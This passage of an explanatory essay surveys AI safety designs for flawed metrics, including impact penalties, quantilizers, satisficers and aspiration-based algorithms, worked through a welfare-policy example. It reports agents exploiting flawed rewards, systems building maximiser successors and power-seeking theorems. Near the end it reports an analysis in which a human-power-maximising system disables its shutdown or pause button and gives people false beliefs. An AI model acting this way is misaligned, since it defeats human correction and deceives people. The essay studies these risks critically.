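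Newer models do better in more familiar settings, but they still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of those that achieved the requested goal. The benchmark compares each change with what the user had authorised, not with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Authorisation can separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, which a baseline can't do, but somebody has to define what is authorised for each task.

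### When change is the aim

A welfare programme exists to change people's lives, so a penalty on change works against its purpose. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The system chooses the reaction that produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the waste from another reaction is harmless. Changing λ doesn't help, because the measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. For the same reason, the penalty discourages unexpected benefits.

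In the running example, the outcome depends heavily on what the penalty counts. Suppose policy A is the baseline, D cuts public services by 4 units, C cuts them by 3 and B adds 3. The system maximises the measured total minus λ times the change.

| What the penalty counts | Chosen with a small λ | Chosen with a large λ | Where the choice switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes in measured welfare | D | A | λ = 1 |
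| Only losses in measured welfare | D | D | Never |
| Only losses in true welfare | D | B | λ = 2.5 |
| All changes in services | D | A | λ = 2 |
| Only cuts in services | D | B | λ = 1.25 |

When the penalty counts all changes, the system goes straight from the self-defeating policy to doing nothing, and no weight makes B the outright winner. Turner suggests starting with a large λ and lowering it until the system does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer skips over it, from inaction straight to harm. The first and fourth rows have no useful range.

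Counting only losses gives a better result, provided that the designer looks beyond the inflated survey and picks something that the harmful policy damages. For example, a penalty on cuts in services excludes D without any measurement of true welfare. This is the most promising use of a side-effect penalty here, but it gives up the protection against disabling the off switch, which came from counting gains. A designer could count all changes in the system's own power and only losses in people's circumstances, although none of the experiments above tested that combination.

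Both published measures concern what the system itself could still do, and don't directly track people's circumstances. A policy that humiliates benefit claimants may leave the system's options unchanged, and Turner acknowledges that distant effects may not show up in the extra goals.

Turner's later theory explains when preserving options makes sense. Suppose a system doesn't know its true goal, but at each step people reveal it with probability p. Until then, its best policy is to maximise

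(1 − p) × average reward now + p × average reward achievable once it knows the goal,

where both averages run over the possible goals. The second term is the reason to keep options open, and it disappears as p approaches zero. If nobody will ever find out what true welfare was, the theory recommends simply maximising the current best guess. Turner also warns that a system which values its own options may resist correction in order to keep them.

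Even measuring departure from a baseline is difficult in a complex society, because small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences, and almost anything a government does leads to a different world from the one where it did nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories, so that the penalty doesn't count random differences as effects of the policy. They also propose asking people for guidance when the penalty is high, instead of simply subtracting it from the reward. This is probably the better use of the penalty for a welfare programme, because people can approve a large change that helps and reject an equally large one that harms.

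## Choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

A high enough score can outweigh any penalty on departures from ordinary behaviour. With a quantilizer, no action can be more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, however high its score. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group.

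A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some reference policy, such as what human staff do now. It ranks the actions by the metric and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their reference probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 0.1, the system behaves like staff on the tenth of their decisions that the metric ranks highest. With q = 1 it copies the staff, and as q approaches zero it ends up picking the highest-scoring action that staff ever take.

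MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system told to reduce cancer rates. The system could do this by causing more deaths from another illness, and that plan might score highly on an imperfect metric. Human staff would almost never choose it, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely choose it either.

### Why harm can grow only by a factor of 1/q

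Let r_i be the reference probability of action i and p_i its probability under the quantilizer. The reference probabilities of the actions that the system keeps add up to q, so it divides each by q to make them add up to 1. An action at the cut-off may fit only partly within the fraction, in which case it gets less than r_i / q. Every action below the cut-off gets zero. Therefore

p_i ≤ r_i / q for every action i.

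If action i does an amount of harm h_i, which is zero or more, it follows that

sum of p_i h_i ≤ (1/q) × sum of r_i h_i.

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the reference policy, or ten times when q = 0.1. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

No other rule within this limit gets a higher average score, because the quantilizer gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. A rule that exceeds the limit for even one action loses the guarantee, since that action might cause all the harm.

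Only the ranking of the scores matters, not their size, so enormous scores are less dangerous than under a KL penalty. In the earlier example, the reference policy corrupted the survey records one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100 million decisions.

### The four policies under a quantilizer

Suppose again that staff choose A 80 per cent of the time, B 15 per cent, C 4 per cent and D 1 per cent. D has the highest measured total, followed by C, B and A. With q = 0.1, the top tenth contains all of D's 1 per cent, all of C's 4 per cent and 5 of B's 15 percentage points. Dividing by 0.1 gives D a probability of 10 per cent, C 40 per cent and B 50 per cent.

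| q | A | B | C | D | Expected measured total | Expected true total | Second person's expected true welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the reference policy) | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 10.7 | 10.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 11.5 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 75% | 20% | 5% | 13.7 | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 15.6 | 13.6 | 2.4 |
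| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 16.5 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 18.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The best setting gives a true total of 13.6, compared with 11.4 for the best KL penalty and 13.0 for the best chi-squared penalty. But it does this by choosing C 80 per cent of the time, which is bad for the second person. A designer who cares about distribution would prefer q = 0.2, where the total is only slightly lower and the second person does a little better than under the reference policy.

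Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn in *Embedded Agency* that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a "possibly sudden" failure. In the example, each reduction in q from 1 to 0.05 raises both the measured and the true total, so even a designer who could observe average true welfare would see no reason to stop. Reducing q once more, to 0.01, takes the true total from the highest in the table to the lowest.

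The failure comes as q approaches the combined reference probability of the inflated actions. That probability is 1 per cent here, but the designer usually doesn't know it. Checking individual decisions would give more warning than checking averages, because at q = 0.05 the system already picks D one time in five.

Demski and Garrabrant describe how a designer could set q with less guesswork. If the metric overestimates true value by at most c on average under the reference policy, it overestimates the quantilizer's choices by at most c/q on average. In the example, the metric overstates D by 10 points and staff choose D 1 per cent of the time, so c is 0.1. The true total is therefore at least the measured total minus 0.1/q. This lower bound is highest at q = 0.05, where it equals 15.6 − 2 = 13.6, so a designer who knew c could find the best setting without knowing which policy was inflated.

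However, the method is very sensitive to errors in the estimate of c. If the designer estimates c at anything below 0.03, the guarantee appears highest at q = 0.01, where the system always picks D. As with estimates of a proxy's correlation, a sample of ordinary decisions that happened to miss D would lead the designer to estimate c as zero.

### Errors in both directions

The bound multiplies the reference policy's expected harm by 1/q, so it is useful only if that harm is small. An ordinary action with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million points has an expected harm of 100 points. At q = 0.01, the bound allows 10,000.

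A less obvious assumption is that the metric errs only by overestimating. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's guarantee to metrics that can also underrate an action by up to u points. If the metric's net overestimate under the reference policy is at most k on average, then

expected true value ≥ expected measured value − k/q − u(1 − q)/q.

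With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the guarantee in the running example is 14.3 − 1 = 13.3 when u is zero. If u is 1 point, the guarantee drops by another 9 points to 4.3, far below the status quo. It drops this much because underestimates can offset overestimates in the average. If a metric underrates nine tenths of ordinary actions by a point each, it can overrate the top tenth by 10 points each while its average error stays at 0.1.

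Carey proves that when a metric's overestimates and underestimates are both unlimited, only copying the reference policy has any guarantee. When only the underestimates are unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either copying the reference policy or maximising outright. A quantilizer therefore has the best worst-case guarantee only if the metric can't underrate actions by much. Most welfare metrics probably fail this condition, because they miss some benefits as well as some harms. A survey of adults, for example, underrates a policy that mainly helps small children.

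MIRI reports that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of a ministry's ordinary decisions gain 100 points in ways the survey misses and the other half lose 100, so the staff break even on average. If the tenth of decisions that score highest on the survey all came from the losing half, a quantilizer choosing among them would lose 100 points every time. This would not violate the bound, which limits the harm but does not preserve the benefits that used to offset it.

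### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a designer would get a trusted distribution. The natural source is a record of what people have done, but this has the same weakness here as it does with a KL penalty. If officials already coach answers 80 per cent of the time, any q up to 0.8 makes the system pick D every time, and any q below 1 does worse than the officials.

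Choosing at random offers little protection unless the reference distribution makes harmful actions rare. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes among the decision-makers it analyses quantilizers with a uniform reference distribution, which treats all outcomes as equally ordinary. "Retargetable" means roughly that changing the system's goal redirects its choices. Suppose a system ranks 100 possible outcomes, 90 of which require it to keep control of a budget. Under most ways of scoring the outcomes, most of the top ten will be among those 90. A quantilizer that chooses uniformly from the top ten will then usually keep control of the budget.

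What the system randomises over also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. In one example, a single action leads to a good state with an accurate reward of almost 1. Every other action leads to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. Agents that add randomness to their choice of action spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. The paper's quantilizing agent instead picks its target at random from the states with high observed rewards. If one such state in 100 is corrupt, the agent aims for it 1 per cent of the time, however many actions lead there.

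Even a good reference policy stops protecting against bad actions if the designer keeps updating it. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 replaces the staff in the running example, and its decisions become the record for the next version. The new reference policy picks D 10 per cent of the time, so the next quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks D. Two rounds at 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.01 on the original record.

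Engineers use this repetition deliberately in the cross-entropy method. The method tests a sample of solutions, shifts its distribution towards the highest-scoring percentage and starts again. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) describes it as a powerful tool for search. A designer who wants a quantilizer's protection therefore has to keep the system's own decisions out of the reference record, or at least count all the rounds together when setting q.

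Taylor suggests relying less on the trusted distribution by using a "targeted-impact" quantilizer, which needs to have a low impact only in a domain the designer specifies. This could allow more of the benefits of maximising elsewhere, but the designer has to know in which domain the harm could occur.

### Many decisions in a row

The bound covers a single draw, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.1 in the running example, the system picks D in 10 per cent of decisions. Over ten decisions, it has a 65 per cent chance of picking D at least once, compared with 9.6 per cent for the staff.

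If the harms from separate decisions simply add up, total expected harm is still at most ten times the staff's. But some harms depend on a combination of decisions. Suppose a town has three clinics. Closing one does little harm because patients can use the others, but closing all three leaves them with no care. If staff would close each clinic independently with a probability of 1 per cent, they would close all three one time in a million. A quantilizer that closes each independently with a probability of 10 per cent would close all three one time in a thousand. This probability grows by a factor of (1/q)³, and with T decisions the factor can reach (1/q)^T.

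The designer can restore the original bound by quantilizing once over whole sequences of decisions. The system then ranks complete plans by total score and draws one at random from the top tenth of those that staff would produce. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be if staff chose, so expected harm grows at most tenfold, even when the harm depends on a combination of decisions.

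This protection gives up most of the benefit, because good and bad luck largely cancel out in a long plan and the best tenth of ordinary plans are only slightly better than average. Over 100 independent decisions in the running example, the top tenth of plans average a measured total of about 11.0 per decision, compared with 14.3 from quantilizing each decision separately and 10.7 from the staff's own choices. A designer could use separate draws where decisions affect different people and a single draw where their effects combine, but would need to know which decisions are which.

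### Successors that choose differently

A common objection to systems that settle for good enough is that they might build a maximiser to do their work, since a maximiser would easily meet the standard. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this problem if handing over to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. By the bound, if staff would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100,000.

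Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. They say it doesn't seem likely to "tile", meaning to produce successors that make decisions the same way.

Both points can be right, because the reply covers only cases where building such a successor is unusual. Suppose that in 1 per cent of their decisions, staff at an ordinary organisation commission planning software that maximises the survey total, and that commissioning it has the highest expected score. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would then commission it 20 per cent of the time. After that, the software makes the decisions and the limit on the original system no longer protects anyone. The objection is stronger for an AI system that does AI research, since building new optimisers is ordinary work in that field.

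### The few tests

Direct tests of quantilizers seem to be rare, and none are known from 2025 or 2026. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the discussion site GreaterWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Carey's 2019 paper reports the clearest direct test, using three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward and a set of human demonstrations. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line, but the reward is how far right it is at each step. In Hopper, a robot should stay up and move forward, but the reward is how far it leans. In Video Pinball, the reward is the game's own score, but the true score deducts points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. People provided 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

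To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the flawed reward. The maximising agents exploited the flawed reward in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

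The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximising agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, which represents the status quo, but those with larger q did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong, since imitation was one of them.

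Pinball is also the only one of the three tasks covered by the theoretical guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward can only be a deduction. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks only approximated one from a limited sample. The experiment is reasonable evidence that quantilizing prevents the worst exploits, but weak evidence that it improves on what people already do.

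Best-of-N selection is similar to a quantilizer. It can return a reply only if that reply appears among the N draws, which has a probability of at most N times the reply's original probability. Expected harm is therefore at most N times the model's own, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. In the running example without a floor, picking the best of ten proposals gives an average true total of 12.8, compared with 13.3 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a proof that the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 for ten draws. This limit disappears if N can grow indefinitely.

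*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer version on models that control robots from images and instructions. The system draws 75 candidate actions, scores them with a learned verifier, and picks one at random with a preference for high scores. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, while a very weak preference lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and rule violations across every type of verifier error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest. Unlike a quantilizer, this method uses the size of the scores, so an action with a hugely inflated score could still be very likely to be picked.

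Another approach keeps best-of-N selection but corrects the scores. Like quantilization, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the risk that a reward model is accurate only on typical replies. It subtracts a penalty meant to be small for typical replies and large for unusual ones, so that the adjusted score doesn't exceed the true one. If this works, the system can safely pick the top reply. But a penalty based on how typical a reply looks can be too small for an exploit that resembles ordinary behaviour. The quantilizer's bound, by contrast, holds however an action looks, provided the action was rare under the reference policy.

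## Aiming at a target range instead of a maximum

A quantilizer limits how often a system takes rare actions, but it still prefers higher scores. A designer could instead name a score that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon described this way of choosing, satisficing, in a 1956 article on rational choice. AI researchers use the word for at least three designs that behave quite differently:

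- A threshold system accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set level.
- A capped maximiser maximises a score that stops counting at the level.
- A target-seeking system steers its expected score to a value or into a range, so a score can be too high as well as too low. PPO-SAT, which trained a dialogue model towards fixed reward values, is an example.

### Thresholds and capped scores

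The table uses the running example to compare three ways a threshold system can choose among the options that pass. Staff choose each policy as often as before. The last three columns give the expected true total.

| Level for the measured total | Policies that pass | Pick any at random | Pick in proportion to what staff do | Pick the one staff choose most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C, D | 11.5 | 10.6 | 10 (A) |
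| 13 | B, C, D | 12.0 | 13.2 | 13 (B) |
| 15 | C, D | 11.5 | 13.6 | 15 (C) |
| 18 | D | 8 | 8 | 8 (D) |

D passes at every level, because a threshold excludes only scores that are too low. Picking among the options that pass, in proportion to how often staff choose them, gives the same results as a quantilizer whose cut-off is a score instead of a fraction.

A capped maximiser gains nothing from exceeding the cap, but uncertainty can still lead it to pick the policy with the highest score. If the cap is 13 and every score were certain, B, C and D would tie. In a real system, scores are never certain. Suppose each policy's measured total follows a bell curve around its usual value, with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of reaching 13 is then about 7 per cent for A, 50 per cent for B, 84 per cent for C and 99 per cent for D. The system picks D because it also has the highest expected capped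 score.

The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* describes a version of this problem from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine's only goal is to make ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, it can still gain by becoming more certain that there are ten, so it may keep using resources indefinitely. A welfare system with a capped score might similarly keep spending on repeat surveys or coaching to be sure of the result.

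### Whether a satisficer becomes a maximiser

A satisficer doesn't have this incentive, because it can stop once an option's expected score reaches a threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer may be just as dangerous as a maximiser if it can rewrite itself. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, so putting one in charge gives an expected score at least as high as leaving the satisficer in charge. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can therefore also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. When the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is easier.

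This argument shows that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable option for a satisficer, but not that a satisficer would choose it. Several people made this objection in the discussion under the post. A system that can already reach its required level has no reason to change, and what it does depends on how it chooses among acceptable options.

Sometimes, however, a system will miss its target if it stays a satisficer. One commenter describes a game show in which a system needs an expected nine paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it is offered nine, but it can refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The system can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximiser or by committing in advance to refuse the nine. A system that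 chooses whole plans in advance would make that commitment anyway, so it wouldn't need to rewrite itself. Either way, it behaves in this game as a maximiser would.

Requiring the system to stay above the level permanently doesn't fix this. According to the same discussion, a system that must never let its expected score fall below the level could blind itself or switch itself off once it got there. For a welfare programme, that would mean cancelling the next survey, because the expected score can't fall if no new information arrives.

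Another commenter suggests a score that counts only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. A paperclip maximiser would overshoot this range, so the system has a reason not to become or build one. Armstrong replies that such a system already maximises a different, bounded function. That is true of the commenter's version, but a system can also meet a target without maximising anything.

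### How an aspiration passes from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for aiming at a target range. The work is connected to SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that pursue targets instead of maximising.

The designer chooses one or more evaluation metrics, such as measured welfare, spending and waiting times, without assuming that more of any of them is better. The designer then specifies an aspiration set, the region in which the expected totals of these metrics should fall. For example, an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each sets the number of fruit at ten and the total cost at no more than ten euros. The aspiration set must be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

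The system has to avoid actions that put the aspiration out of reach, so it must determine which totals it can still achieve from each state. The exact set of these totals can have a very complicated shape, so Dima and colleagues use a simpler shape inside it, called a reference simplex. They take one more reference policy than there are metrics and calculate each policy's expected totals from every state. These points are the ends of a line segment for one metric, the corners of a triangle for two, and the corners of a tetrahedron for three. The system can achieve any point inside the simplex by choosing among the reference policies with suitable probabilities.

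Suppose a city uses one metric, a measured total, and wants a two-year programme to raise it by 6 points on average. If the city starts with a pilot, it can still achieve any average gain from 2 to 10 points over the two years. Since 6 is in that range, the system can choose the pilot and keep 6 as its aspiration.

The pilot works half the time. If it works, the city can achieve any average gain from 4 to 14 points, and if it fails, any from 0 to 6. The aspiration of 6 was halfway along the pilot's range, so the system moves it halfway along the new range, to 9 after a success and 3 after a failure. These average to the original 6.

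The system can also consider an action that would overshoot. Suppose a large campaign leaves only gains from 8 to 12 possible. The system gives the campaign an aspiration of 8, the closest it can get to 6. It then looks for an action that would undershoot, such as a small leaflet scheme that can gain at most 4. Choosing each action half of the time gives an average gain of (8 + 4)/2 = 6.

With several metrics, the system follows the same steps using sets instead of single numbers:

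1. It picks one candidate action freely from all the actions available, and one more in the direction of each corner of the current simplex.
2. For each candidate, it slides a copy of the aspiration set towards that action's simplex and shrinks the copy until it fits inside.
3. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of these copies inside the original aspiration set, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.
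4. It draws an action, observes the next state, and moves and shrinks the aspiration again to fit that state's simplex.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will end up inside the original aspiration set if the system's model of the world is correct, the number of states is finite, no state can recur, and the aspiration set overlaps the reference simplex at the start. The guarantee covers only averages. In the city's case, the system aims for a gain of 9 or 3 after the pilot, never for 6.

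The algorithm needs fairly little computation. Preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Each step then takes time proportional to the number of actions and polynomial in the number of metrics, regardless of the number of states. The researchers couldn't prove a limit on how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but their tests on small random environments suggest that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of metrics, d. If the candidate policies' results were spread evenly in all directions around the target, the average would be exactly 2d + 1 attempts, or seven for three metrics.

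An instruction to achieve at least a certain total is a special case in which the range extends up to the maximum. Even then, the system can behave less like a maximiser than an ordinary satisficer does. As it moves and shrinks the range to fit new states, the top of the range can drop below the highest total still possible, and the system then avoids that total.

The same method can set targets for the probability of events, such as at least a 95 per cent chance of a good event and at most a 1 per cent chance of a bad one. This partly answers Bostrom's example, because the system has no reason to pursue certainty once it reaches 95 per cent.

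### Many ways to reach the same target

In the running example, policy B meets a target of 13 for the measured total, and its true total is also 13. The system can also meet the target in expectation by choosing A with probability 5/8 and D with probability 3/8. The expected measured total is then 10 × 5/8 + 18 × 3/8 = 13, but the expected true total is 10 × 5/8 + 8 × 3/8 = 9.25, which is worse than leaving things as they are.

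| Target for the expected measured total | Highest possible chance of D | Lowest possible true total | Highest possible true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 25% | 9.5 | 12 |
| 13 | 37.5% | 9.25 | 13 |
| 15 | 62.5% | 8.75 | 15 |
| 16 | 75% | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| 18 | 100% | 8 | 8 |

A moderate target helps somewhat here because it limits the chance of D, while a threshold would allow D every time. But any target above 10 can still leave people worse off on average than they would be under the status quo.

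Separate targets for each person don't close the gap. Suppose the designer sets the targets at B's measured scores, 7 for the first person and 6 for the second. The system can match both scores on average by choosing A about 59 per cent of the time, C 9 per cent and D 32 per cent, which gives a true total of 9.8.

Adding a metric that coaching doesn't inflate helps more. In the earlier version of the example, D cut services by 4 units, C cut them by 3 and B added 3. If the designer asks for a measured total of 13 and for services not to fall on average, the system can choose D at most a quarter of the time, and the true total can't fall below 10.5, which is slightly better than the status quo. But, as with a side-effect penalty, the designer has to guess what the harmful policy damages.

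Because a target leaves the system so much freedom, it needs further criteria for choosing the means. Dima and colleagues suggest several that could guide the choice of candidate actions:

- **Low variance.** The system prefers actions that keep the final totals close to their averages. In the example, B has no variance, while the lottery between A and D has a variance of 15, so this criterion selects B.
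- **Low disordering potential.** The system avoids states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether by malfunctioning or on purpose. The measure is the highest entropy (a standard measure of unpredictability) that any policy could give the future from that state. If the system could choose among four actions with certain and different results, the value would be ln 4, or about 1.4. With two such actions, it would be about 0.7.
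- **Closeness to a default policy.** The system prefers what people usually do, as measured by KL divergence. Among the lotteries with a measured total of 13, the one closest to the staff's behaviour picks D about 16 per cent of the time and has a true total of about 11.4.
- **Information gain.** If its model of the world may be wrong, the system prefers actions that would improve the model.

Minimising variance does best in this example, but only because coaching people gives erratic results. If officials could coach people gently enough for the measured total to be exactly 13 every time, that policy would have no variance either, and the criterion would not exclude the deception.

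The researchers don't want the system to optimise any of these criteria, since that would bring back the original problem. They suggest taking a weighted sum of the criteria and drawing an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions that score well. They compare this method to quantilization and argue that an adequate action chosen at random is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. As with a quantilizer, this holds only if harmful actions are rare among those the system draws from. They ran no experiments on whether the criteria prevent harm.

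### Favouring outcomes that keep options open

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a reason to doubt the common hope that a system with modest standards will also seek little power. The theorem covers any rule that chooses among options using only their expected scores, including satisficers, quantilizers and maximisers.

Suppose a system can reach a small set of outcomes or a larger one, and the larger set contains n copies of the smaller. Roughly, this means that relabelling the outcomes can turn the small set into n different parts of the large set without changing what is available overall. Any fixed list of scores can be assigned to the outcomes in different ways. By the theorem, at least n times as many of these assignments make the system favour the large set as make it favour the small one. Staying active and keeping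 resources usually leave more outcomes open, so the large set tends to be the one that involves power.

The paper uses Pac-Man as an example, with three possible outcomes: being killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximiser stays alive in the four versions where a fruit scores 10, and dies in the other two. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes scoring at least 3 always stays alive in the two versions where death scores 0. In the other four, death and one fruit both score at least 3, so it stays alive half the time. It therefore favours survival in two versions and never favours death.

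Averaged over the six versions, both systems stay alive two thirds of the time, the same rate as picking an outcome at random. So the theorem doesn't support the idea that satisficing reduces power-seeking, but it doesn't show that satisficers have a special drive for power either. Much of the result comes from there being more outcomes in which the system stays alive.

The theorem would also cover a system that chooses at random among options whose expected scores fall in a target range. It doesn't cover one that uses criteria such as low disordering potential or closeness to a default policy, because those depend on more than the scores. That is a good argument for including such criteria, though it doesn't show that they would work.

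The theorem's practical importance depends on whether counting reshuffled scores is informative about the goals developers will actually give their systems. Developers don't pick goals at random, and a welfare target might belong to the minority that favour giving up control. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for many different goals. A particular system may not seek power even when power would be useful for its goal. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI. They also exclude systems whose choices can't be redirected by changing their goals, but expect more capable training methods to produce systems that are easier to redirect.

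### Softly maximising human power

In August 2025, Jobst Heitzig, one of Dima's co-authors, proposed a system that maximises, though not strictly, people's ability to achieve whatever goals they may have (Heitzig and Potham, 2025, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*). The system doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goals, which the researchers regard as changeable and impossible to identify reliably.

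A possible goal in their model is an event, such as being in a certain place at a certain time. For each person and each possible goal, the system estimates the chance that the person would succeed if they tried. The estimate allows for mistakes, limited information, habits and what other people are likely to do. A person's power is then

W = log₂ X, where X = sum over possible goals of (chance of success)^ζ.

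Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 in their test. Someone who can choose between two goals and be sure of achieving either has X = 2, which is 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, has four possible goals and can achieve each with probability 1/2. X is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so this person has 0 bits. A value of ζ above 1 therefore gives the system a reason to make people's choices more reliable.

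To combine people, the system adds up 1/X over everyone and tries to keep this sum low. The formula, written with the researchers' other settings, is

U = −(sum over people of X^(−ξ))^η,

where ξ is 1 and η is slightly above 1. The first setting makes the system averse to inequality between people, and the second makes it averse to inequality over time.

Suppose two people each have 1 bit, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the system takes away the first person's only choice, that person's term rises from 1/2 to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however much power the second person gains. This protects a person's last choice in much the same way as a floor. Above that level, a large enough gain to one person can offset a loss to another. Taking one option from someone who has many requires giving at least two to someone equally well off, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

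The same formula applied to measured scores in the running example would rank C last, because the second person's score of 2 contributes 1/2 to the sum. But it would rank D first, because both people report 9. Aversion to inequality, like a floor, doesn't correct inflated scores. Protecting against D requires measuring what people can do instead of what they report.

Human power is still a proxy, and Heitzig and Potham accept that their metric leaves out some aspects of it. Strict maximisation could push those aspects to very bad levels, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. They therefore have the system choose each action with a probability proportional to

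(−Q)^(−β),

where Q is the action's expected long-term value. Q is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. With their setting of β = 5, an action with a Q of −1 is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as one with a Q of −2.

This is a weak limit. If an error in the metric gives some action a Q of −0.1, that action becomes 100,000 times as likely as one with a Q of −1. Unlike a quantilizer, the rule has no trusted distribution that keeps the probability of unusual actions low, so most of the safety would have to come from the metric.

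Heitzig and Potham also work out what the system would do in several simple situations, and much of this behaviour is attractive. The system would usually split resources equally and publicly commit itself to responding to people's instructions. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have many. In one model, the best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person chooses, which gives 19 options when b is 3 and ζ is 2. The system would also ask for confirmation before obeying, and would ask twice if the error rate were 10 per cent and the person were patient.

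More worryingly, the system might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make cooperation harder. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, since people would lose its help for good, and it might disable its pause button if it considered itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham think it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. But that total is the system's own estimate, so it can't show whether the behaviour is good for people. A system that overestimates its usefulness would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it. Heitzig and Potham also warn that faulty training could lead to "wishful thinking" about human abilities.

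Their only learning experiment used a small grid world with one simulated human and one robot. A locked door stood between the human and a goal the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is a success for the basic idea, because nobody rewarded the robot for any of those steps. But with only one human, the experiment couldn't test the aversion to inequality. It also didn't compare soft maximisation with strict maximisation, or give the robot a way to raise the human's estimated power without raising their actual power.

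## Threshold targets in schools, hospitals and poverty policy

Governments have long judged schools, hospitals and welfare programmes by how many people reach a set level, such as a pass mark or a maximum wait. Unlike a floor, such a target doesn't require everyone to reach the level. Each person who misses it counts as one failure, however large the miss, so an official judged on the count has a reason to help people who are just short of the level and ignore those who are far from it.

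### The arithmetic of a poverty headcount

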